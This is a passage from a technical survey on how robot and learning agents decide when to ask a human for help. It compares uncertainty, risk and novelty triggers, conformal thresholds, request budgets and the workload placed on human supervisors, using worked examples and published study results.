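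Celemin and Kober (2023), in *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback*, tested the method with simulated teachers whose feedback was wrong 40% of the time. They gave every learner about the same amount of feedback, so the second trigger could not raise scores just by getting more help. In CartPole, where the best score is 200, a learner that asked only because of epistemic uncertainty scored 107.6, while one that also asked about contradictions scored 129.3. The second trigger also improved scores in three Atari games, most clearly in Pong, where the average rose from 4.8 to 12.5.

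The benefit was much larger if the teacher concentrated when asked. The score was 198.2 in a version of the CartPole test where the simulated teacher made no mistakes when the agent asked about a contradiction. Real teachers probably fall in between, since an alert may get their attention but cannot guarantee a correct answer.

Fourteen people with no background in robotics or machine learning then trained agents to play a skiing game. Each person spent ten minutes with every version, in random order, and a smiley appeared when the agent requested feedback. This directly compared the two triggers, separately and together. Scores in the game are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

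| Average per person | No requests | Epistemic only | Contradictions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | −15,387 | −10,872 | −8,554 | −7,752 |
| Items of feedback given | 14,473 | 13,196 | 12,049 | 10,432 |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 68.2 | 58.9 | 44.6 | 42.5 |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 42.9 | 35.0 | 29.3 | 25.7 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to 2) | 0.43 | 0.66 | 1.05 | 0.77 |

The contradiction trigger did better than the epistemic one on every measure. Using both gave the best score with the least feedback, but people were less satisfied with the combination than with the contradiction trigger alone, and Celemin and Kober report that people also found it slightly more irritating.

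This is rare evidence from real people, but it comes from one game and a small group, and the averages are reported without any measure of spread. The contradiction signal also rises when the policy has not yet learned a perfectly consistent lesson, so some of its advantage may come from detecting unfinished learning. Because the signal measures inconsistent teaching, its success is little evidence for or against return variance as a trigger. Nuttall's control tasks come closer to that question, but those experiments compared an ensemble and a variance network as alternatives.

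A fifth version also learned from silence. If the agent kept asking for more than about 1.3 seconds and the teacher did nothing, it treated its current behaviour as correct. Scores improved to −7,034, and people gave about 1,200 fewer items of feedback. A teacher who had stopped watching would unknowingly approve mistakes, although the method includes a signal the teacher can use to suspend the rule.

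### Novelty and the risk of failure

Under the doubt rule of Menda and colleagues, a robot can become familiar with a dangerous place and stop asking for help there. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a second trigger to try to prevent this. Its robot, which also learns by imitation, asks for help when a state is *novel*, meaning that an ensemble of policies disagrees about the action, or *risky*, meaning that the robot is unlikely to complete the task from there.

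To estimate risk, the robot learns a Q-function whose only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The result is roughly the probability of success under its current policy, discounted for the time it takes, and

risk = 1 − Q.

Risk in this sense is easy to confuse with aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the robot succeeds with probability p. Ignoring the discount, its risk is 1 − p, but the variance of its return is p(1 − p).

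| Chance of success | Risk of failure | Return variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 |

A trigger based on variance cannot distinguish a robot that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails. It would also miss a robot that is stuck because it has wedged a ring against the side of a cylinder, which can happen in the peg task that Hoque and colleagues used.

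A high risk of failure may also be reducible. The robot may fail because its policy is bad, in which case a few demonstrations could make the same state safe. Risk therefore reflects both chance and lack of skill, while aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to exclude anything the agent could learn.

The risk estimate also has weaknesses. It is higher when the goal is farther away, even if the robot is certain to reach it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot certain to reach its goal in 50 steps has a Q-value of about 0.61 and hence a risk of 0.39. In unfamiliar states the estimate may be entirely wrong, and Hoque and colleagues advise trusting it only near the training data. The novelty trigger covers the other states, but neither trigger measures aleatoric uncertainty.

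Hoque and colleagues also specify when the expert should hand back control. The robot must choose nearly the same action as the person, and its risk must be below the median risk of the states it has visited, which is a stricter limit than the one that triggers a request. Like the commitment period in the driving study, these conditions prevent control from passing back and forth at every step, but they end the help when the robot seems able to continue rather than after a fixed number of steps.

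In the experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg, and a real person gave help through a keyboard. The table compares the full method with versions that each lack one trigger.

| Trigger | Human actions per successful attempt in training | Success alone | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
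| Both | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

After training with both triggers, the robot succeeded by itself about 50% more often than after training with the novelty trigger alone. Part of this advantage may be due to the amount of teaching, since the person supplied more than five times as many actions. But the version with only the risk trigger received nearly as much teaching as the version with both and did no better than novelty alone, so the amount of teaching is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

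When help was available after training, novelty mattered more than risk. The robot that used only risk asked for help about once in every three successful attempts and still failed in eight of its 20 attempts, so it must often have been in trouble without detecting it. Using both signals produced only two more successes than novelty alone, which is too few to mean much.

Together, the two triggers also led to almost twice as many requests as intended. The designers had set a target of 1% of steps and given each trigger its own threshold to match. Novelty prompted a switch to the person on 1.15% of steps, and risk on another 0.79%.

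Whether ThriftyDAgger reduces the person's workload depends on how long each switch takes. Hoque and colleagues calculate the person's burden as the number of interruptions multiplied by the sum of the switching time and the actions per interruption. SafeDAgger, which relies on the difference between the robot's action and the expert's, needed 3.89 interruptions and 19.8 human actions per successful training attempt, while ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interruptions and 43.6 actions. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less work for the person only if each switch takes more than about eight time steps.

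Ten people then each supervised three of these simulated robots at once while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the person found an average of 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger with longer interventions, the averages were 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs. ThriftyDAgger also interrupted people less often, 7.9 times compared with 10.0.

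In another condition, the people had no card game and watched the robots, stepping in when they thought it necessary. The robots then completed only 5.1 tasks. In Amir and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment, a watcher chose better moments for help than the learner did, but that watcher was a program that didn't tire and had only one agent to follow. People watching three robots at once can easily miss the one that needs help. The robot study doesn't show how much each trigger contributed, because the participants never worked with a version that used only one.

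## Whether help would change the outcome

Neither uncertainty signal measures whether the expert would do better than the agent. The rule they stand in for compares two expected returns:

ask when V_help(s) − V_alone(s) > c

V_alone(s) is the expected return if the agent handles state s by itself, V_help(s) is the expected return if the expert helps, and c is the cost of asking, in the same units as the reward. The *gain* from help is V_help(s) − V_alone(s). *Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents* (2023) defines a similar quantity for navigating robots, as the expected reduction in cost from an act of assistance. It also separates two kinds of help, placing the robot where it meant to go and telling it where it is. These can have different gains in the same state.

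The cost c can include whatever the expert has to neglect in order to answer. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), a robot collects objects while its supervisor also tracks a moving target, and the robot's expected reward for each choice covers both tasks.

### Four places on the route

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for a successful delivery and 0 for a failed one, and each request costs 1. Its route includes four awkward places:

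- At an unfamiliar fork, one path leads to the door and the other is a dead end. The robot can only guess, so it succeeds 50% of the time. An expert who remembers the way 95% of the time raises the expected return from 5 to 9.5.
- A delivery hatch with a faulty sensor opens on half of all attempts, whoever is driving. The robot has used it hundreds of times and knows the odds. Help changes nothing.
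- At a junction where a parked van blocks the view, the robot succeeds 80% of the time. An expert who can see round the van succeeds 98% of the time.
- The robot has wedged a wheel against a kerb. It has been stuck there before and has never freed itself, but an expert with a joystick can free it 95% of the time.

The table shows the gain in each place and the two variances that a perfectly accurate ensemble would give for the robot acting alone.

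| Place | Success alone | Success with help | Gain | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar fork | 50% | 95% | 4.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Faulty hatch | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Blind junction | 80% | 98% | 1.8 | 0 | 16 |
| Wedged wheel | 0% | 95% | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |

With only two possible returns, 0 and 10, the variance cannot exceed 25. The hatch reaches that maximum, although help is useless there. Help produces the largest gain for the wedged wheel, which has no epistemic or aleatoric variance.

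A robot that asks whenever either variance is above 10 would ask at the fork, the hatch and the junction. Its gains add up to 6.3, and subtracting 3 for the three requests leaves it 3.3 better off than if it had never asked. A robot that knew the gains would ask about the wheel instead of the hatch, which would leave it 12.8 better off.

Epistemic uncertainty is a good guide to how much help would improve the outcome when the expert knows what the agent doesn't and a wrong choice would have serious consequences. It is misleading when the robot would succeed anyway or when the building is new to the expert too. Aleatoric uncertainty is a good guide when the expert can see more than the agent, has steadier hands or knows how to avoid the problem, but not when everyone faces the same odds. *REALM* (2025) describes a robot that estimates the value of several kinds of help from how much its own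 possible actions vary. The paper explicitly assumes that the human knows what to do and can resolve the robot's uncertainty almost optimally, which no human can do at the hatch.

Neither epistemic nor aleatoric uncertainty detects a failure that the agent can predict with confidence, but the risk estimate of Hoque and colleagues does. That estimate also sets an upper limit on the gain from help. If the robot succeeds alone with probability p, help can add at most 10(1 − p), so with a cost of 1, asking can't produce a net gain on the present delivery when p is 90% or more. The actual gain can be lower than the limit. At the hatch, the limit is 5 but the gain is 0.

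### What the answer is worth tomorrow

When an agent is still learning, help can improve later deliveries as well as the present one. Suppose the robot gets through a narrow door 90% of the time, and a demonstration would raise this to 95%. The immediate gain is 0.5, too little to justify asking. If the improvement lasts for the robot's next ten visits, the demonstration is worth another 5. The robot learns much less from an answer at the blind junction, because the traffic will be different tomorrow.

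The value of the expert's help also depends on how easily the agent could learn without it. At the fork, the robot would discover the dead end after one wrong turn, so the expert mainly saves it a single failed delivery. If the wrong turn led into the canal, learning by mistake would do much more harm.

This can make uncertainty a reason *not* to ask. The robots of Rigter and colleagues predict their own chance of success p̂ from earlier attempts in similar states, along with a standard deviation σ that is large where they have few attempts to go on. Their main experiments set the cost of a demonstration at 1 and of a failure at 5, and assumed that a human demonstration always succeeds. The robot then asks when

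p̂ + ασ < 0.8,

where α controls how willing it is to experiment. With α = 1 and p̂ = 0.7, it asks if σ is 0.05 but tries by itself if σ is 0.2, because the attempt will show how good it really is. Most uncertainty triggers would do the reverse.

Rigter and colleagues used prerecorded human demonstrations to compare this rule with giving all the demonstrations at the start. In a simulated block-pushing task, the rule's average total cost over 1,200 attempts was 758 to 820, depending on α, compared with 934 to 1,029 for the alternative. In an easier navigation task, the best versions of the two methods had similar costs, at 358 and 349. On a real robot driving through a partly closed door, both methods used 142 demonstrations in 400 attempts. The costs imply 60 failures with selective requests and 75 without, but each method had only one run.

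The selective robot also seemed to learn more from its demonstrations. With demonstrations limited to 120, it reached a high success rate sooner than the robot that received all of them at the start, probably because it asked for help where it still had no good policy.

### Asking somebody to accept a risk

Sometimes the person cannot lower the risk but should still be the one to decide whether to take it. With a slip counted as −20, crossing the ice returns 7.55 on average. Suppose a detour always returns 7. By the robot's own calculation, a person who chooses the detour lowers its expected return by 0.55, so the robot has no reason to ask.

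But a designer chose the −20. The person responsible for accidents on campus might value a slip at −60. Crossing would then be worth only 5.55, and the detour would gain 1.45, which is more than the penalty for asking. The robot can't learn that person's valuation from its own returns, however accurate its estimates are.

This is probably the best argument for asking when outcomes are random. The expert doesn't need to slip less often than the robot, or know anything about ice, to help. The answer may also hold for more than one crossing, for instance if the expert tells the robot never to cross when pedestrians are nearby.

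### Knowing when it is stuck

An agent can estimate its uncertainty from its own experience. To estimate the gain from asking for help, it also needs to know what happens with help, but on any one occasion it sees only the outcome with help or the outcome without it. The penalty-trained agent in Singi and colleagues' grids learned about both outcomes by calling the expert throughout training. Other researchers have looked for methods that require less expert help.

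The simplest approach is to learn only which states have a hopeless V_alone and assume that help will work in them. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) does this with PAINT, a method for agents that practise for long periods without supervision. The help is a reset, in which somebody puts everything back in its starting position. A robot arm that has pushed a mug off the table can keep moving for hours without learning anything about handling mugs. Xie and colleagues call such a state irreversible.

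PAINT trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a state is reversible, and the agent asks for a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. The agent also learns to avoid irreversible states, because every step into one earns less than the lowest ordinary reward.

The classifier needs labels from a person, and Xie and colleagues reduce the work with a binary search. Every state before the first irreversible one is reversible and every state after it is irreversible, so the person only has to find that one state. In a record of 1,000 steps, the person first checks step 500, then step 750 if the mug is still on the table or step 250 if it isn't, and so on. Labeling about ten steps this way determines the labels for all 1,000, and the person can do it while resetting the robot.

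In a simulated maze with trenches, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. In two simulated manipulation tasks, agents needed 1,021 and 2,083 labels and asked for 80 and 124 resets, far fewer than with two earlier methods in which the agent also decides when to ask. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets, about as many as a version that received a label at each of its three million steps.

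These agents detect the wedged wheel, which neither variance reveals. They are less reliable when a new kind of trap appears late in training. The classifier may judge the trap reversible, and because it gets new labels only at a reset, the agent can be stuck for a long time before anyone corrects it. The classifier also made the opposite mistake in the maze, where it ended up marking everything except the path to the goal as irreversible. Xie and colleagues point out that this kept the agent from wasting time elsewhere, but a robot that called a person every time it strayed from its path would ask for help too often.

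PAINT also asks for help only after the robot's mug has fallen on the floor. That is fine for practice, but a delivery robot at risk of driving into a canal should ask beforehand.

### The price of a request

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates both sides of the comparison. The agent is a small language model that does household tasks in a text simulation, such as finding an object that somebody may have moved. Its help comes from a stronger language model or a search program that tries out several actions, not from a human.

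They first trained a model to predict p(s), the agent's chance of finishing the task from state s. The lowest prediction during a task was a good indication of whether the agent would fail. But in the harder set of tasks, asking for help whenever p(s) was low did no better than asking at random. With about one request per task, the agent succeeded in 42.5% of tasks, compared with 47.5% when it asked at random.

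Min and colleagues found that the agent kept toggling between asking for help and acting alone. The expert took one good step, p(s) rose above the threshold, and the agent took over again and soon got into difficulty again. Each request looked justified, but the series of requests brought no progress, because one good action helps little if the agent cannot follow it up.

Their solution is to charge a price r for every request and count the later requests as well. The agent asks when

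extra chance of success > r × extra expected requests.

Suppose asking now raises the chance of success from 40% to 70% and the expected number of requests from 0.5 to 1.5. The agent pays one request for 30 percentage points, so it asks if r is below 0.3. In a state that leads to toggling, asking might raise the chance of success only from 40% to 45% and lead to three extra requests, so r would have to be below about 0.017. (In the formula that Min and colleagues actually compute, each expected number of requests is first multiplied by the corresponding chance of success.)

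The method has three stages:

1. The researchers run the agent on 1,000 training tasks with help at random moments, from never to always, and record which states follow with and without help.
2. For a given price, a program works backwards through these records to find the best decision in every state. This takes minutes, so the researchers can try different prices until the expected number of requests fits the budget.
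3. They train another language model to copy those decisions, so that it can make them in tasks it has never encountered.

The table shows the results in the harder tasks, with the stronger language model as the expert.

| Rule | Success | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 30.0% | 0 |
| Ask at random, 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| Ask when p(s) is low | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Compare gain with price | 62.5% | 1.0 |
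| Always ask | 67.5% | 7.8 |

One well-timed request thus gave most of the benefit of nearly eight. But the lead over random requests was only six tasks out of 40 test tasks. The lead also depended on which expert helped. With help from the search program, the learned rule succeeded in 45% of tasks and random requests in 43%, both with 1.4 requests per task.

The main obstacle to using this method with people is the first stage, in which the robot asks for help at random. This stage runs 1,000 tasks three times each at seven rates of help. If the training tasks are about as long as the test tasks, this comes to roughly 90,000 calls to the expert. Researchers can collect the records once and reuse them for any budget, but 90,000 calls is still far more than people would answer.

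### Watching for progress to stop

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, use a signal closer to what a human supervisor looks for. In their experiments, a real robot arm learns tasks such as inserting a memory module or folding a towel, and an operator can take over with a hand controller. They argue that most of the operator's work comes from attempts that are not dangerous but have stopped making progress.

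A low estimated value is a poor sign of this, because a robot often passes through low-value states while it is lining up a part or adjusting its grip. UniIntervene therefore looks at the trend. With V between 0 at the start of a task and 1 at completion, it computes

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

over the last eight steps, where ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago. The expected progress is 0.005 per step, and recent steps count for more. If the value has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps, R is about 0.02. If it rose by 0.02 on each of seven steps and then fell by 0.05, R is still negative, because the earlier progress outweighs the drop.

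A network learns to predict R, and the system intervenes when the predicted R is zero or higher. (The factor 1 − V is supposed to make interventions less likely near the end of a task. With this threshold it shouldn't matter, since it changes the size of R but not its sign.)

When the robot needs an intervention, a program first searches a memory of past attempts for a similar difficulty, finds a better state that the robot later reached, and tries to steer the arm there. The operator handles the difficulties that remain.

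Over the five tasks, robots trained this way succeeded in 88% of test attempts, and a human had control for 14.6% of training steps. When the operator alone chose when to step in, the figures were 81% and 34.3%. Part of the reduction in human control comes from the recovery program, not from better timing. When Deng and colleagues removed only the trend signal in two of the tasks, success fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of four attempts in 40, and the human share of training steps rose from 11.1% to 16.9%.

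UniIntervene needs recorded successes and failures to learn the value estimate, and a library of past recoveries for each task. It also doesn't estimate V_help, so a delivery robot making no progress while it waits for a slow lift might call for help, although nobody can make the lift come sooner.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, add the missing comparison. During training, their system learns the value of letting the robot's policy act and of handing over to either of two helper programs, with a penalty for each call. The value of letting the policy act is hard to estimate because it changes as the robot improves, and a system that always calls a reliable helper will never detect the improvement. Lin and colleagues therefore make the policy act alone from time to time, and for longer if it does well. In a task with a ring, the policy's success rate rose from 0 to 88%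 during training, and its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

Humans controlled only 0.77% of training steps on average, but the robot had help on 56% of them. One of the helpers was a program with a built-in plan for each task, and success fell to zero in both tasks where the researchers removed it. The system doesn't learn the value of calling the human, who steps in only for safety. So these results show that an agent can learn the gain from automated help while it trains, but they don't show that it could learn when to call a person.

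### Predicting whether a person will help

Help from people varies much more than help from a program. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to account for this variation while exploring unfamiliar ground. A remote operator can help by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to.

The network predicts how much progress the robot will make by itself ("autonomy") and how much progress will follow if the operator steps in ("helpfulness"). A third output gives the Q-values for asking for help and for continuing alone, and these alone determine the decision. The network is trained to make the two predictions so that it learns features relevant to that decision. The robot asked mostly when predicted autonomy was low, and among those states it asked more often when predicted helpfulness was high.

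Jiang and colleagues trained the network on 134 simulated exploration runs, in which models of novice and expert operators provided the help. They had fitted these models to the behaviour of 27 people in an earlier study. The robot therefore needed no expert while it learned, but someone first had to record many interventions and their outcomes.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with alerts from the learned policy. The fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. The participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time.

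| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX questionnaire) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more ground than with the fixed rule, and people received fewer alerts and reported less workload. These differences were all statistically significant, but the differences in trust were not. People rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful. Even the fixed rule reduced average workload compared with no alerts, and participants explained that alerts spared them from constantly watching the robot while they checked photographs.

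The "helpfulness" that the network predicts measures progress after an intervention without subtracting what the robot would have achieved alone, so it is not quite the gain. The training reward has the same flaw. Ordinary progress earns 1 point, while a request followed by help and progress earns between 6 and 11, even if the robot was about to get free by itself.

To check how much help mattered, Jiang and colleagues picked 40 random states in the simulator and replayed each with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help, so the simulated operators did make a difference on average. The test provides little evidence about whether the policy picks the states where help makes the most difference, because it used random states rather than those where the robot had asked for help.

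The simulations also included a simpler rule, under which the agent asks for help when predicted autonomy is below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness is above 0.2. This rule achieved nearly 60% of the learned policy's improvement in explored area over the fixed rule. A designer with records of past interventions could therefore get much of the benefit by applying thresholds to these two predictions.

This is some of the best evidence that a robot should consider whether help will work, because real people answered the requests and had other work to do. The study shows that predicting the benefit of help can work better than simply checking whether the robot has stopped making progress. But the participants never worked with a robot that asked because it was uncertain, so the study doesn't show whether predicting the benefit would also work better than an ensemble or an estimate of return variance,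 neither of which needs records of human help.

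## Thresholds, budgets and the load on the human

An agent that asks for help when it is uncertain needs an uncertainty threshold, which largely determines how often it asks the person.

### Where the threshold comes from

Designers can set a threshold by hand, such as the 0.11 in the earlier corridor example, but the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. If they doubled every reward, every variance would quadruple. A junction's variance of 0.04 would rise to 0.16 and start to trigger requests, even though the robot had the same information as before.

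Setting the threshold as a percentile avoids this problem. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) ran a trained agent through its training levels of a video game and recorded the probability of its preferred action at every step. With the 20th percentile as the threshold, the agent asks for help whenever that probability is lower than it was on 80% of the training steps. In new levels, the request rate was very close to the chosen percentage. This makes the human's workload easy to plan, but it also suggests that the signal missed a difference between the new levels and the training levels that misled the agent. A signal that reflected this difference would have produced more requests than planned.

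A rolling window compares each uncertainty value with the agent's own recent values, as in the driving agent of Abouelazm and colleagues. If the threshold is the window's 90th percentile, the agent asks for help on about 10% of steps once the values are stable, however competent it is. If its variances ranged evenly from 0 to 1 in the first week and from 0 to 0.001 a year later, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.0009 and the request rate would stay the same. With two such signals, as in that driving agent, the rate stays between 10% and 20%.

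The rate drops below 10% while the robot is learning quickly, because new values tend to be lower than those in the window, and it jumps when the robot first enters the new wing. But if the robot stays there without learning, the window fills with high values and the rate returns to 10%. A rolling threshold suits a training run with a steady supply of help, but a deployed robot needs at least a fixed minimum value below which it never asks.

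The person can also start by setting a budget. ThriftyDAgger (Hoque and colleagues) lets the supervisor choose the share of steps on which the robot may request help, then sets each threshold at the matching percentile of all the states the robot has visited. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are available. A hard cap on the number of requests limits the workload more strictly, but the robot may use up its requests before it reaches a hazard such as ice.

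### A threshold with a guarantee

With all of these methods, the designers still don't know how often the robot will fail. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples with known answers, can guarantee a success rate under certain assumptions. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to build KnowNo, in which a language model plans for a robot:

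1. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and proposes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model might give the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35. With a threshold of 0.2, both options remain, so the robot asks.

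To set the threshold, the researchers collect 400 scenarios and label the correct option in each. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. They sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a success rate of 85%, they take the 341st score (0.85 × 401 = 340.85, rounded up). If that score is 0.8, the threshold is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

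If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It is among the lowest 341 with a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%. In those cases the robot has kept the correct option, and either carries it out or lets the person pick it. (An unlucky set of 400 examples could still give a lower success rate, so Ren and colleagues calibrate a little more strictly, which makes the guarantee hold for 99% of such sets.)

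In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the whole sequence gets a single score: the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option at any step. The resulting threshold applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the complete task.

The language model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. A weaker model gives correct options lower probabilities, which lowers the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. In a set of kitchen tasks, the plan was correct in 87% of cases with both PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, but the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

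The assumptions are more demanding. A robot calibrated in the old buildings has no guarantee in the new wing, where a guarantee matters most. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, the text describes all the relevant objects, and the robot can carry out its plans. With PaLM-2L, a real robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The 85% is also an average, so the success rate could be 95% in ordinary scenarios and 50% in rare ones.

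The guarantee doesn't limit the number of requests either. When a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target of 75%, its plans were correct in 76% of 50 trials. But the robot asked for help on 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a set total, asked on 72% of steps for the same share of correct plans. KnowNo is designed to keep the average number of options small, but a choice between two options interrupts a person just as a choice among four does. Labelling the 400 examples also took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for sequences.

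The same counting could set an uncertainty threshold for the delivery robot. Suppose the designers have 99 independent records of places where it needed help. If it asks whenever its uncertainty is at or above the fifth-lowest value in those records, it will miss no more than 5% of similar places on average. But that value may be so low that the robot asks almost everywhere.

### Eight requests or a thousand

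The same threshold can create very different amounts of work for the person, depending on whether it applies to epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the robot crosses a yard where the return has a variance of 4. The epistemic variance after n visits is 4/n, so it falls to 0.5 after eight visits and the requests stop. The aleatoric variance stays at 4, so it triggers 1,000 requests over 1,000 visits. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the epistemic trigger takes up four minutes of the person's time and the aleatoric trigger more than eight hours.

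Changing the threshold also affects the two signals differently. Halving it to 0.25 doubles the epistemic requests from eight to sixteen. For the aleatoric signal, any threshold below 4 gives 1,000 requests and any threshold of 4 or more gives none. Setting the aleatoric threshold therefore amounts to deciding whether a person should help every time in this yard, and the designers could make that decision once instead of leaving it to the robot.

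The epistemic workload doesn't always disappear, however. The robot makes another eight requests for each new place, so if it sees 125 new places, it will also make 1,000 requests. If the designers stop training after four visits, the variance stays at 1 and the robot asks on every later visit.

### Mostly false alarms

When risky steps are rare, even a fairly accurate trigger can send a person mostly unnecessary requests. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 steps and needs help on 100 of them. Its trigger catches 80% of these risky steps and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. The robot then makes 80 useful requests and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 unnecessary ones, so only about one in seven requests is useful. It also fails to ask for help on the other 20 risky steps.

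Catching 95% of the risky steps would barely change the person's experience, because only 95 of 590 requests would be useful. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the total to 179 requests, 80 of them useful.

The proportion of useful requests falls as the robot improves. If only 10 of the 10,000 steps are risky, the same trigger produces about 508 requests, and eight of them are useful. Someone who finds nothing wrong sixty times in a row may well stop looking closely. This calculation is a little pessimistic, because risky steps usually come in stretches and one request can cover a whole stretch, but false alarms can come in stretches too.

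### Comparing agents that ask

The *request rate*, the share of steps on which the agent asks, is 5.75% in this example. It isn't enough to rank agents, because an agent that never asks has the lowest rate. Trinh and colleagues therefore compare performance at a fixed request rate. They run each agent with many thresholds and plot its average reward against the resulting rate. A trigger is better if it yields a higher average reward at every rate. The comparison should include an agent that asks at random, because almost any help from a good expert raises the reward.

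*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each step of help. The penalty is α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that always asks for help has a net return of about zero. The researchers measure the net return at several values of α and take the area under the resulting curve.

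Suppose an expert earns 10 over 50 steps, so each step of help costs 0.2α. Three agents might compare as follows.

| Agent | Steps of help | Return before costs | Net return, α = 0.2 | Net return, α = 0.8 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 50 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Never asks | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Asks selectively | 10 | 9 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 8 |

The area gives equal weight to every penalty for asking for help, although most users have a rough idea of which penalty fits their case. When the penalty is small, always asking is better than never asking, even though its area is smaller. The measure also applies the same total penalty to ten separate steps of help as to one stretch of ten steps. This makes little difference to the programs that act as the expert in this benchmark, but a person would notice being interrupted ten times instead of once.

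An average return can also hide *missed risky states*, such as the 20 in the earlier example. These are hard to count unless researchers have a simulator in which they can replay the state without help. With a real robot, they may only discover a risky state when the robot fails there.

### What a request costs a person

Before people can help, they have to stop what they are doing, take the controls and work out what is going on. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, include this in the measure of burden that ThriftyDAgger later adapted:

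burden = L × number of switches + number of human actions

Each intervention needs two switches, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. The burden is 20L + 20 for ten interventions of two actions each, and 4L + 20 for two interventions of ten actions each. If L is 5, these burdens are 120 and 40, though both involve 20 actions.

SafeDAgger tends to produce short interventions. It gives the supervisor control when a classifier predicts that the robot's action would be far from the supervisor's, and returns control to the robot as soon as the prediction improves. LazyDAgger starts an intervention in the same way but ends it only when the robot's proposed action is within a stricter threshold of the supervisor's actual action. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 avoids rapid switching in a similar way.

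LazyDAgger reduced switches by 79%, 56% and 46% in three simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained program as the supervisor. A person then helped a robot arm that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, but the robot no longer learned from the help. The totals cover ten attempts with each method.

| Method | Successful attempts | Switches | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
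| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

By the formula, LazyDAgger was less work for the human if a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action, which is almost certain with a real person. In the simulated tasks, the break-even points were 0, 4.3 and 7.6 actions. In both of LazyDAgger's failures on the fabric task, the robot didn't ask for help even though its action was far from the supervisor's.

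The formula assumes that the robot can pause while it waits. The delivery robot can stop in the corridor, but not once it is sliding on the ice. If it travels at one metre per second and the person takes ten seconds to respond, it has to ask ten metres before the ice. Return variance helps here because it is already high before the robot reaches the danger.

Robots also lose time while they wait for human help. In the three-robot study by Hoque and colleagues, the robots stood idle for an average of 26 time steps with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 37 with LazyDAgger and 38 with SafeDAgger.

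An agent can request help rarely and still leave the human in control much of the time. ThriftyDAgger's target of 1% of steps limits how often an intervention starts, not how long it lasts. In successful training attempts at the peg task, the human was in control about 42% of the time.

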